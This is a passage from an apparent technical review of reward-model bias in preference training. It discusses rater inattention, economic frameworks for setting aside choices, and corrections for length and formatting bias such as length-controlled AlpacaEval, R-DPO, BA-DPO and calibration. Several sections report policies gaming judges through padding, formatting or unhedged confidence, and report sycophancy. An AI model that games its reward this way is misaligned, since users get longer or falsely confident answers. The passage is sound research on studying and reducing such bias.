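Users are short of time too, which is a good reason to let a reward model learn some of these preferences. If a user needs one step from a 500-word answer, reading all of it takes about two minutes at average speed, while a heading that leads them to the right 100 words cuts that to about 25 seconds. A rater with three minutes may notice this benefit more readily than a rater with thirty, so hurried raters could be better judges of what hurried users need. Longer answers can also save time if they settle the user's next question or contain a warning the user would not have known to ask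 for. Overcorrecting with length control, so that the reward model has no preference for length, would lose this benefit.

The same argument counts against padding, because users who read the whole response spend time on extra words that a skimming rater skips. The padded reviews in Goldberg's trial were 487 words longer than the originals, which adds about two minutes of reading but no new content. Users who skim as raters do would lose less time, but they would also miss errors in the padding.

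The economists Angeletos and Sastry ask what needs correcting if people are inattentive because attention isn't worth the mental effort. When a shopper doesn't bother to compare prices, there may be little to correct, since the same person saves the effort and pays the higher price. A rater's inattention is different because the rater saves the effort while other people get the resulting answers.

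Suppose a right label is worth five times as much to users as it is to the rater. With an information cost of 1, the rater reads only enough to be right 73% of the time. A rater with the same information cost who valued a right label as much as users do would take in about nine times as much information and be right 99% of the time. The first rater's strategy is therefore optimal, given the cost of reading, for the rater but not for users.

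Cohen (2021) notes in *Section 6*, a set of lecture slides on behavioural welfare economics, that the same behaviour can affect welfare differently depending on whether the cost behind it counts as part of a person's welfare. The user's reading time counts, because the user spends it on every answer they read. The rater's reading time is a cost of producing data, and the developer can pay for more of it.

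Length is also a weaker clue to quality when a model does the writing. A long, detailed text takes a person effort to write, but a policy can easily add 400 words, and training on the preference for length pushes it to do so.

### Choices made without attention

Economists usually infer what is good for someone from that person's choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep this approach but let the analyst set some choices aside. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect the choice but should not affect the evaluation, such as the order of the options or which one is the default.

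One proposed way to separate features of the response from ancillary conditions is to ask what would change if somebody else made the choice. If a planner has to give a person either a red car or a green one, the planner can ask which the person would pick, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. By this test, headings are part of the response, since they are still there when the user reads it. A rater's three-minute timer is an ancillary condition, because the user never faces it.

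Under their cautious criterion, one option is "unambiguously chosen" over another if people never pick the other when both are available. A developer could apply it by showing raters the same pairs of responses under a three-minute and a thirty-minute timer. If raters pick the longer response both times, the developer should respect the choice. If their choice changes with the timer, the developer needs a reason to discard one of the two choices.

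For Bernheim and Rangel, the main reason to disregard a choice is that the person misperceived the options. They imagine someone who picks one option when they hear the descriptions and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we trust the choice the person made after hearing the descriptions. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors wrongly believe the road is clear, and crossing would be reasonable if it were. The same reasoning applies to a rater who picks a response without seeing the error in its last paragraph, so the developer can drop the label without blaming the rater.

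They would accept fairly simple evidence of misperception, such as the person's own admission that they overlooked something, or a test showing that they ignored critical information. Where such evidence is missing but the conditions look poor, they propose treating the choices as suspect for now and checking whether the conclusions depend on them. For raters, the comprehension questions that de Langis and colleagues suggested would provide the evidence. Without it, a developer could train one reward model with the three-minute labels and one without, and compare the results. The evidence has to concern how the rater judged, because a developer who discards votes for going to the longer response is only imposing a different taste.

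The approach is hard to apply if nearly every judgment is suspect. Participants in the reading experiment skipped many words, and there is no natural threshold for how much reading is enough. For people whose choices are almost all suspect, such as those with dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people. A developer could use expert raters this way, but experts may want different things from an answer than ordinary users do.

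They also propose keeping choices that form a coherent pattern and ignoring isolated anomalies. This would fail badly here, because a rater who always picks the longer response makes perfectly coherent choices.

They also prove that when departures from standard choice are small, ignoring them gives nearly the right evaluation. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer comparing existing responses, but less so for training, which can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the policy.

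### Costly reading or a mistaken belief

Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, divide the reasons people fail to use available information into frictions and mental gaps. Frictions include the effort of searching and paying attention, while mental gaps include false beliefs and relevant facts that don't come to mind. A rater who knows how often longer responses are better but finds it hard work to read them faces a friction, whereas one who still trusts length after the policy has learned to pad its responses has a mental gap.

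According to Handel and Schwartzstein, the cause of people's mistakes matters little for a policy that steers them firmly towards better options, but it is essential for predicting the effect of a policy that targets one cause. A developer that has experts relabel the pairs doesn't need to know why the original raters went wrong, but it does need to know before paying for longer deadlines or warning raters about padding.

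In the earlier example of the outdated rule, correcting the rater's false belief raised their accuracy from 65% to 73%. Halving the information cost instead raised it to 85%, even with the belief still false, because a rater who reads more relies less on what they expected. Doing both raised it to 88%. Giving a rater more time can therefore improve accuracy more than correcting a false belief, at least if the rater was already reading a little.

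Handel and Schwartzstein warn that the two causes are hard to tell apart in practice, and that most of the highly cited research on such losses assumes one cause or lumps several together. Steering raters' labels also requires an estimate of the true value, which developers usually lack. The distinction doesn't settle which labels to keep either, because a rater who never reads the responses because reading takes too much effort may have no false beliefs and still give an uninformative label.

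### Raters whose choice does not change

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) study choices that change with seemingly arbitrary features of a situation, which they call frames. Their example is whether a pension plan enrols workers automatically. Under suitable assumptions, they can recover the preferences of people who would choose the same way in every frame.

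When raters compare two responses, the frame could be which one is padded. Suppose half of the raters compare A and B with A padded, and the other half with B padded. In the first group 70% choose A, and in the second 40% do. If padding never makes a rater less likely to choose a response, then 40% of raters would choose A either way, 30% would choose B either way, and 30% would choose whichever is padded. Among raters whose choice doesn't depend on the padding, 40 in 70, or 57%, prefer A.

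We can't tell from the experiment what the other 30% prefer, so the share of all raters who prefer A could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Goldin and Reck say that extending the result to everyone requires understanding how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. Raters who follow the padding might be beginners who want more explanation. If so, a developer who learned only from the other raters would neglect beginners. Some careful readers might reject a response because of its padding, which would make the assumption behind the calculation false.

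The method works only if the frame has no value of its own. If a developer switches a list from one response to the other and the rater's choice follows the list, the rater may simply like lists. Padding, screen order and time limits make better frames. Even then, raters can be consistently wrong. For example, if none of them notices that a tax answer relies on a repealed rule, their choices will be the same in every frame.

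### Ratings without a settled preference

The economic methods assume that a preference exists for at least some of the choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI training often wrongly assumes that people have a preference. They cite sixty years of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion.

They place ratings on a spectrum by how much each reveals about a person's values. A non-attitude, an answer from someone with no real opinion, reveals nothing. A constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, reveals a little. A genuine preference reveals the most. They add a category for measurement artifacts, such as a score from someone who misunderstood the scale, which also reveal nothing. They recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, treating constructed preferences with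 caution, redesigning tasks that produce artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets, including PRISM, in which people score AI responses. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response to the same prompt. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so we can't infer from them how many of all ratings are non-attitudes. Some of the repeated exchanges also seem to come from the middle of conversations, so the person may have been reacting to something that had changed.

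In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. This analysis used only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

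Ghafouri and colleagues then measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, relative to how much they varied within random sets of prompts that the person had scored. People above the median on this measure rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent people reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

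The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. In its simulated panels of five raters, 17 verdicts flip when the panels contain only the more consistent people, and 11 flip when they contain only the less consistent. The 17 flips would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and all 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, the published figure seems to combine the flips from both simulations, and removing the inconsistent people flips about 11% of verdicts. Two panels of five from the same group would also disagree on some close cases by chance.

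The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. A rater who scores every prompt about self-harm at around 90 will look more consistent than one who distinguishes a question about warning signs from a request for methods, although the second may have read more carefully. The filter could therefore remove some of the most attentive raters, and the data don't show which group was right about harm.

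Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that inattention explains the inconsistency. They reply that it persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it depends on wording and content. This does not rule out inattention, since people can pass a short check without reading every item closely, and someone who is skimming would be especially likely to react to wording. Whether raters are inattentive or have no view matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for more rating time. More time could bring out an inattentive rater's view, but someone with no view about a greeting won't form one in thirty minutes.

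Another objection is that a richer statistical model, such as a Bradley-Terry model with separate parameters for each rater, could account for the inconsistency. They answer that the types of rating need different treatment, because no parameter can recover a preference that a person doesn't have. They accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than the tasks in their examples, and that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better. They also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

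Ghafouri and colleagues' simplest recommendation is to repeat some items and check whether raters give the same answer each time. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 job. Like other checks of self-consistency, this would miss a rater who always picks the longer response, and they agree that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid rating.

### Four things a feature can do for the reader

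None of these methods gives a general rule for length or formatting. The more useful questions are what a feature does for the reader and whether the reader would still want it after checking everything.

| What the feature does | Example | Wanted after checking? | What to do with the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds information | A warning about a drug interaction | Yes | Learn it, crediting the content |
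| Saves reading time | Headings in a long set of instructions | Yes | Learn it for the prompts and users it suits |
| Stands in for checking | Length as a hint of thoroughness | No, the hint is then useless | Get a label from someone who checked |
| Misleads | A sure tone on a false claim | No | Add pairs in which the feature loses |

A bulleted answer often saves reading time. If a user asks how to reset a router and the answer has seven steps, a numbered list helps them keep their place. Attentive raters in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues preferred lists too. But if the user asks why a peace treaty failed, the causes depend on one another, and bullets can drop the reasoning that connects them, so the list explains less even though it looks tidier. A reward model should learn which kinds of question suit a list. Some people prefer paragraphs anyway, so the developer could also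 let users choose.

The test for a padded answer is whether an attentive reader would miss anything if the extra words were deleted. They would miss nothing in Goldberg's padded reviews, so raters who preferred those reviews were at best using length as a substitute for checking the content. The reward model should score the padded version below the original because it takes the user longer to read.

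Most long answers are harder to classify, because one response may contain 200 useful words and 150 words of filler, and a single vote for the whole response rewards both. Asking raters to compare the response with a copy that leaves out the filler would separate the value of the useful words from the effect of the filler, provided someone checks that the copy has lost nothing of value.

A confident tone can be useful if the model sounds sure only when it is likely to be right, because users can then tell which claims to check. If the model states a wrong drug dose in the same tone, users can't tell from the tone that they should check it. A rater without medical knowledge is unlikely to notice the error, so the developer needs someone who can check the dose.

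The reward should depend on how well a response's tone matches the accuracy of its claims, because penalising all confidence would make the model hedge its correct answers too. The developer can only judge this match if it knows whether the claims are true. Where checking every claim is too expensive, the developer could rewrite both responses in the same tone before showing them to raters. The raters would still miss the wrong dose, but their choices would no longer reward the model for sounding sure of it.

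## Statistical corrections for length and style

After raters have chosen between two responses, a developer can estimate how much a surface feature swayed them and subtract that estimate. Rewriting the responses in the same tone, by contrast, changes what raters see.

### Fitting a term and setting it to zero

The usual correction starts from the Bradley-Terry formula and adds a term for length:

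log-odds of choosing A over B = (score of A − score of B) + φ × (length of A − length of B)

The developer fits the scores and the length coefficient φ together, then removes the length term. The remaining scores estimate how raters would have chosen if the two responses had been equally long.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 prompts, and raters pick A's answer 586 times. A's answer is longer in 800 of the pairs and wins 62% of those. It is shorter in the other 200 and wins 45%. Count the length difference as +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and let s be A's lead in score. The log-odds of an A win are 0.49 when its answer is longer and −0.20 when it is shorter, so

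s + φ = 0.49

s − φ = −0.20

This gives φ = 0.345 and s = 0.145. With the length term at zero, the log-odds of A winning are 0.145, which is a win rate of 53.6%. The correction cuts A's margin above 50% from 8.6 percentage points to 3.6.

Whether the new figure of 53.6% is better depends on why A wins more often when its answer is longer. If the extra words don't improve the answer but raters reward them anyway, the new figure is closer to the truth. But if A writes more only when a question needs it, the extra length makes the answer better, and the correction removes a real advantage. The 586 votes fit both explanations because of the non-identification that Xing proved.

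### Correcting a leaderboard

Researchers were controlling for length before chatbot leaderboards existed. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used human comparisons to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model learned to write longer summaries, and its advantage over human-written summaries shrank when the team controlled for length.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, turned the idea into a standard measure. In AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with the answers of a fixed baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate. Dubois and colleagues fit this formula to the verdicts:

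log-odds of beating the baseline = m + φ × tanh(d) + g

Here m is a term for the model, and g accounts for the instruction's difficulty and how much that difficulty affects this model. The length difference, d, is measured in standard deviations. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, an answer that is four standard deviations longer counts for hardly more than one that is two standard deviations longer. The length-controlled win rate is the average probability of winning across the 805 instructions, with the length term set to zero.

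To test the correction, the team told models either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. A good measure of content should change little between the two instructions. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, verbose | Controlled, concise | Controlled, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
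| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |

Controlling for length removed nearly all of the difference for Mixtral and about three-quarters of it for GPT-4 Turbo. For the older GPT-4, the difference fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2, although it became smaller relative to the win rate. That model's concise answers may have left out something useful, or the length term may have captured only part of the judge's preference for longer answers.

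The length control also moved proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, up the rankings. The June 2023 GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer against the baseline's 2,049, and it climbed 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The models that fell most were open models that developers had trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the suspicion that those models had been exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers.

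The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena over 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for the improvement is modest (p = 0.07). Arena voters also tend to prefer longer answers, so the closer agreement mostly suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had preferred them more strongly than the voters do. It does not show that the corrected win rate measures quality.

Length can also stand in for a quality that the regression doesn't measure. Suppose a developer makes a model cut off its answers to the questions it handles badly. Those answers lose because they are bad, but they are also short, so the regression attributes the losses to length and the correction raises the model's score to compensate. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by shrinking the length coefficient φ slightly towards zero, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model's own term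 first. The same error can occur to a lesser degree without any manipulation, whenever a model's weakest answers are also its shortest.

Hu and colleagues also used their length-matched comparisons to re-measure how much preference training had improved a family of open models called Tülu 2. In these comparisons the judge sees real answers of matched length, so no regression is needed to predict its verdict on hypothetical ones. The models with preference training still won more often than those without it, but by less than the raw AlpacaEval win rates had suggested.

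Chatbot Arena's optional control for length and formatting, called style control, extends the Bradley-Terry formula in the same way:

log-odds of A beating B = (score of A − score of B) + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in headings) + …

The Arena's style control has separate terms for lists and bold type. It fits one set of style effects to all votes, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each model. The controlled ranking uses only the model scores, not the style effects, so a model drops if its answers are longer or more heavily formatted than its rivals' and voters reward that. A model that wins through an enthusiastic tone keeps that advantage under this control, which is a reason to have the separate control for sentiment.

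Researchers still rely on the length-controlled win rate. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a main measure of success, and researchers who tested corrected reward models in 2026 also used it.

### A length term inside preference training

Correcting a leaderboard doesn't change what any model learns, so a developer who wants to change that has to put the length term into training. The simplest place is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without first building a reward model.

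DPO uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. If the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/λ), then the policy's own probabilities reveal the score of each response, up to a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. In a comparison the constant cancels:

log-odds of choosing A over B = u = λ × ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − λ × ln(p(B)/p₀(B))

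Here p is the policy's probability for a response and p₀ is the starting model's. Training adjusts p until u fits the raters' choices.

R-DPO, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts α points for each unit of length from the reward before working out the ideal policy. The formula then becomes

log-odds of choosing A over B = u + α × (length of A − length of B)

The length term accounts for part of every win by a longer response, so the policy has less to learn from that win. Suppose raters choose the longer of two responses 62% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.49, and it is 100 tokens longer. If α is 0.005 per token, the length term contributes 0.50, and the policy learns almost nothing about length from these choices. If α is 0.02, the length term contributes 2, so u, the policy's part of the log-odds, has to be about −1.5. The policy then learns to avoid the longer response,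 although raters preferred it.

R-DPO leaves the choice of α to the developer. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, estimate the coefficient instead and allow it to differ between raters. For rater k,

log-odds of choosing A over B = u + bₖ × (f(A) − f(B))

where f is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it does not, and bₖ is the rater's lean towards the feature. The lean acts as a default term. It changes what the rater picks, but the policy does not inherit it. When a rater's choice goes against their lean, training gives the comparison more weight, and when the choice goes with it, less. If both responses have the feature or neither does, the lean has no effect.

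If enough raters have judged the same pairs, the votes determine the differences between raters' leans toward a feature, but not the average lean. Raising every rater's lean by 0.5 and lowering the value of the feature by 0.5 leaves every predicted choice the same. Ferrara and colleagues resolve this by either keeping the starting model's rate of the feature or setting a target rate. They call the choice between the two a normative decision that the labels don't determine.

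BA-DPO was first tested in a setting where the right answer was known. Pairs of responses were signed with names that suggested different genders or races, and 60 raters with known biases were simulated. DPO moved the policy from using each group of names about equally often to using the favoured group's names at least 96% of the time. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift.

Modeling one lean shared by all raters worked about as well for the trained policy as modeling a separate lean for each rater, because the policy has no information about who will judge its answers and can only reflect what raters have in common. Rater identities did help to estimate each simulated rater's own lean, and the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.95 or more. A developer could use such estimates to find raters with unusual leans while still collecting data.

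For length, Ferrara and colleagues used the MultiPref judgments and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters and another with 8 billion. The table's last two columns show how much better each policy predicted held-out choices when one response was long than when neither was.

| Training | Tokens per answer (0.5B) | Tokens per answer (8B) | Prediction gap (0.5B) | Prediction gap (8B) |
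|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | 310 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | 378 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| BA-DPO, one shared lean | 341 | 344 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | 317 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| SamPO, another length correction | 421 | 383 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in answer length. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of it, but Ferrara and colleagues conclude from its negative gap that it reversed the length bias rather than removed it. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's.

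A gap of zero may not be the right target, because pairs with very different lengths may also differ more in quality, in which case even an unbiased policy would predict those choices more easily. The starting model is also a doubtful reference point for length, because the team had fine-tuned it on the responses that most raters chose, and it may already have learned some of their length bias.

Kim and colleagues also try to hold the mix of features steady, but they base that mix on the raters' choices. They use GPT-4o to estimate which qualities, such as format or a friendly tone, decided each choice. They then assign those qualities to new prompts in the same proportions and instruct the model to write accordingly. This slowed the drift towards longer answers over repeated rounds of training, though they had not designed it for that. The method can't distinguish considered preferences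 from shortcuts, so if raters picked tidy answers because they were in a hurry, it would preserve that preference too.

### Reward models with a separate length part

A developer who does train a reward model can split it into a part for quality and a part for length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) pairs a main model with a second one that relies mostly on length, and combines them by multiplying their probabilities. This is the same as adding their log-odds:

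log-odds of choosing A over B = [q(A) − q(B)] + [l(A) − l(B)]

The main model's scores q and the length model's scores l together have to explain the raters' choices, and the developer then trains the policy on q alone. According to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, gave one reward model two outputs for the same purpose. The length part can learn a curve of any shape, so it is more flexible than a single coefficient. But the split still assumes that whatever length can predict in the raters' choices is not quality.

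Huang and colleagues correct an existing reward model without any retraining. They assume that

score = true quality + b(length)

and estimate b by looking at many responses that the model has already scored. The average score of responses with about 300 characters estimates b at 300 characters, and so on for every length. The corrected score is the original minus the average for responses of that length. A 1,000-character answer then earns a high score only if it beats other answers of about 1,000 characters. Their preferred version replaces the simple average with a smooth curve that gives nearby lengths more weight. Fitting it to 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor.

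On RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses, the correction raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.1 points. Individual results ranged from a gain of 9.2 points to a loss of 1.0. A plain penalty of 0.001 points per character raised scores by slightly less, 2.2 points on average. The reward models with the strongest length biases gained most, and those with weak biases hardly changed. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also allows for a curved relationship between length and reward, which it fits with a small additional model during training.

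Averaging by length works only if responses of different lengths are equally good on average, which Huang and colleagues list among their assumptions. That assumption would fail in the earlier example, where the longer response was better in 65% of pairs. The average score would rise with length partly because quality did, so subtracting it would remove the real difference in quality along with the reward model's bias toward length.

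### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from correctness by using questions with known answers. They generated a correct answer of about 170 words to each of a set of school maths problems, then had a language model expand it to about 480 words while keeping it correct.

A reward model converts each response into a long list of numbers, h, before turning that list into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged h over the wordy answers and subtracted the average over the concise ones. This gives a direction, p, that points from concise to wordy. They scaled p to length 1 and then removed it from every response:

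corrected h = h − (p·h) × p

The product p·h measures how far a response lies in the wordy direction. Reward models usually compute the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so this correction still subtracts a term for length. But it measures wordiness by the reward model's own internal signal. That signal was found in pairs where both answers were right, so correctness could not explain the difference between the two answers.

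Researchers tested whether five reward models chose the correct answer over an incorrect one. An older model did better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models did worse, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the direction associated with length narrowed the gap in accuracy between wordy and short correct answers in both the older and newer models.

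On RewardBench2, a successor to RewardBench, the correction lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems (best-of-N selection), accuracy rose slightly with the correction, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The team had to find the direction again for open-ended prompts, where they note that it is harder to measure whether length trades off against correctness.

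The same method works on hedging, but less consistently. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer beginning "I'm not entirely sure", and removing the hedging direction reduced this preference. Fein and colleagues then labeled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether reward models preferred higher confidence when the answer was right. For one model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because that model's preference for confidence already partly matched correctness. Removing only half of the signal avoided this harm to the second model.

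The method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not make the reward models agree less with a user's wrong suggestion without also making them agree less with a correct one.

### Discounting suspect choices

Another option is to leave the response scores alone and trust some choices less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each choice its own β, the attention multiplier, which they interpret as how rational the choice was:

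β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − D)))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias produced the choice. β falls from near 1 when D is well below the threshold t to near 0 when D is well above it, and the constant k sets how sharply it falls.

Suppose four raters compare two responses, and three pick the one that appeals to a known bias. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit puts that response ahead by 1.1. If the judge flags those three choices and gives each a β of 0.1, while the fourth gets 0.9, the fourth choice outweighs the other three, and the best fit puts the other response ahead by about 1.7.

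The β must depend on the choice and not only on the question. If the judge had flagged the whole comparison and given all four raters a β of 0.1, the formula would turn the same 3-to-1 vote into a gap of 11 in favour of the biased response, because such inattentive raters would be expected to produce so clear a majority only if the real difference were huge. Horter and colleagues tie D to the response the rater chose, partly so that a good answer to a misleading question still counts.

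A test of the adjusted β used questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. In the simulated training labels, three out of four choices favoured the biased answer. A model trained on these labels with a fixed β gave the right answer less than 2% of the time. With the adjusted β, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model.

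The gain depended heavily on how often the judge detected the bias. Accuracy improved by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. None of the biases concerned length or formatting. AI judges also tend to favour long answers and lists, so they could easily fail to flag a choice that a hurried rater made on length alone.

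### What the correction needs besides votes

These methods draw on different evidence when they treat a preference as a bias.

| Correction | Information besides the choices | What makes the feature count as a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval, Arena style control | Length, formatting | An assumption that equal style is the fair comparison |
| R-DPO | Length | The developer's choice of α |
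| BA-DPO | The feature, and rater identities for individual leans | The starting model's rate or a chosen target |
| Separate length part, calibration | Length | An assumption that quality does not depend on length |
| Removing a direction | Answers known to be correct | Pairs that are equally correct |
| Adjusting β | An AI judge and some questions with known answers | The judge's verdict |

Rater identities can show which raters prefer length or style more strongly than others, but not whether a preference that all raters share is an error. Horter and colleagues cite a 2024 method that adjusts β using signals such as clicks and time spent, but the developer also has to check these signals against cases where the better response is known. For most open-ended prompts, nobody knows in advance which response is better, so the developer falls back on the assumptions in the last column.

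### Corrections that remove too much

When those assumptions are wrong, the correction can reduce accuracy. Bu and colleagues found this on prompts where raters favour long answers, though they treated the raters' own choices as correct. A newer test used maths problems with checkable answers.

*Reward Bias Substitution* applied the calibration by Huang and colleagues to five reward models and used them for best-of-N selection. When all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual prompts, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of those cases the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On maths problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and the accuracy of one model's selected answers fell by 3.6 points.

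Results within a prompt matter more than results across prompts because a policy always chooses among answers to the same prompt. Suppose some prompts need short answers and others need long ones, and a reward model gives higher scores on the prompts that need long answers. Length makes no difference to its scores within any single prompt, but across all prompts the average score rises by 0.5 for every 100 words. The calibration subtracts that slope everywhere, so a 500-word answer now loses a full point relative to a 300-word answer to the same prompt, a bias the reward model didn't have before the correction.

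A developer can reduce this risk by estimating the length effect within prompts, if each prompt has enough responses. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation within prompts on AlpacaEval and found that removing the wordy direction reduced its average size from 0.10 to 0.04, outperforming the calibration. Even a perfect within-prompt correction would treat a useful extra step as padding.

### Pressure that moves to another feature

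A correction can also shorten a model's answers but make them worse in some other way. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
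| How well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and response length would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy the same as in the starting model, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

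Under a length penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, a model gains 1.2 points by dropping a 15-token caveat, and reward models already tend to score unhedged answers higher. The penalty therefore also rewards the model for sounding sure. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls this redirection of pressure bias substitution. The penalty may also have reduced accuracy by leaving the model less room to work towards an answer, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the first.

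Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift with formatting. At its published strength of α = 0.02, R-DPO shortened the 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half their starting length. The share of answers with formatting such as headings and lists rose to 70%, compared with 62% under plain DPO and 58% in the starting model. The raters favoured both length and formatting, and when the correction limited length, the policy used more formatting.

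A penalty on length might also favor flattery, because responses that agree with the user can be shorter. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In the reinforcement learning experiment, however, the penalty made no significant difference to how often the model gave in to users.

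Researchers usually check a correction by testing the reward model on a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected, even if the tester knows the true value of every response. The outcome depends on the responses the policy later produces, which depend on the starting model. The same corrected reward model can therefore help one starting model and harm another, even though its test results are the same in both cases.

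The paper's survey of 30 published corrections found that five had reduced the true reward in at least one setting. Studies of another 12 reported gains in the trained policy but did not track the other features that matter, so the bias may have shifted to those features. Studies of the remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true performance.

It recommends a test in which the corrected reward model is used to train a policy or select answers, starting from at least two different models, and the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers are reported. Best-of-N selection takes much less compute than a full training run. The test covers only the listed features, so a policy that had become more enthusiastic instead would still pass.
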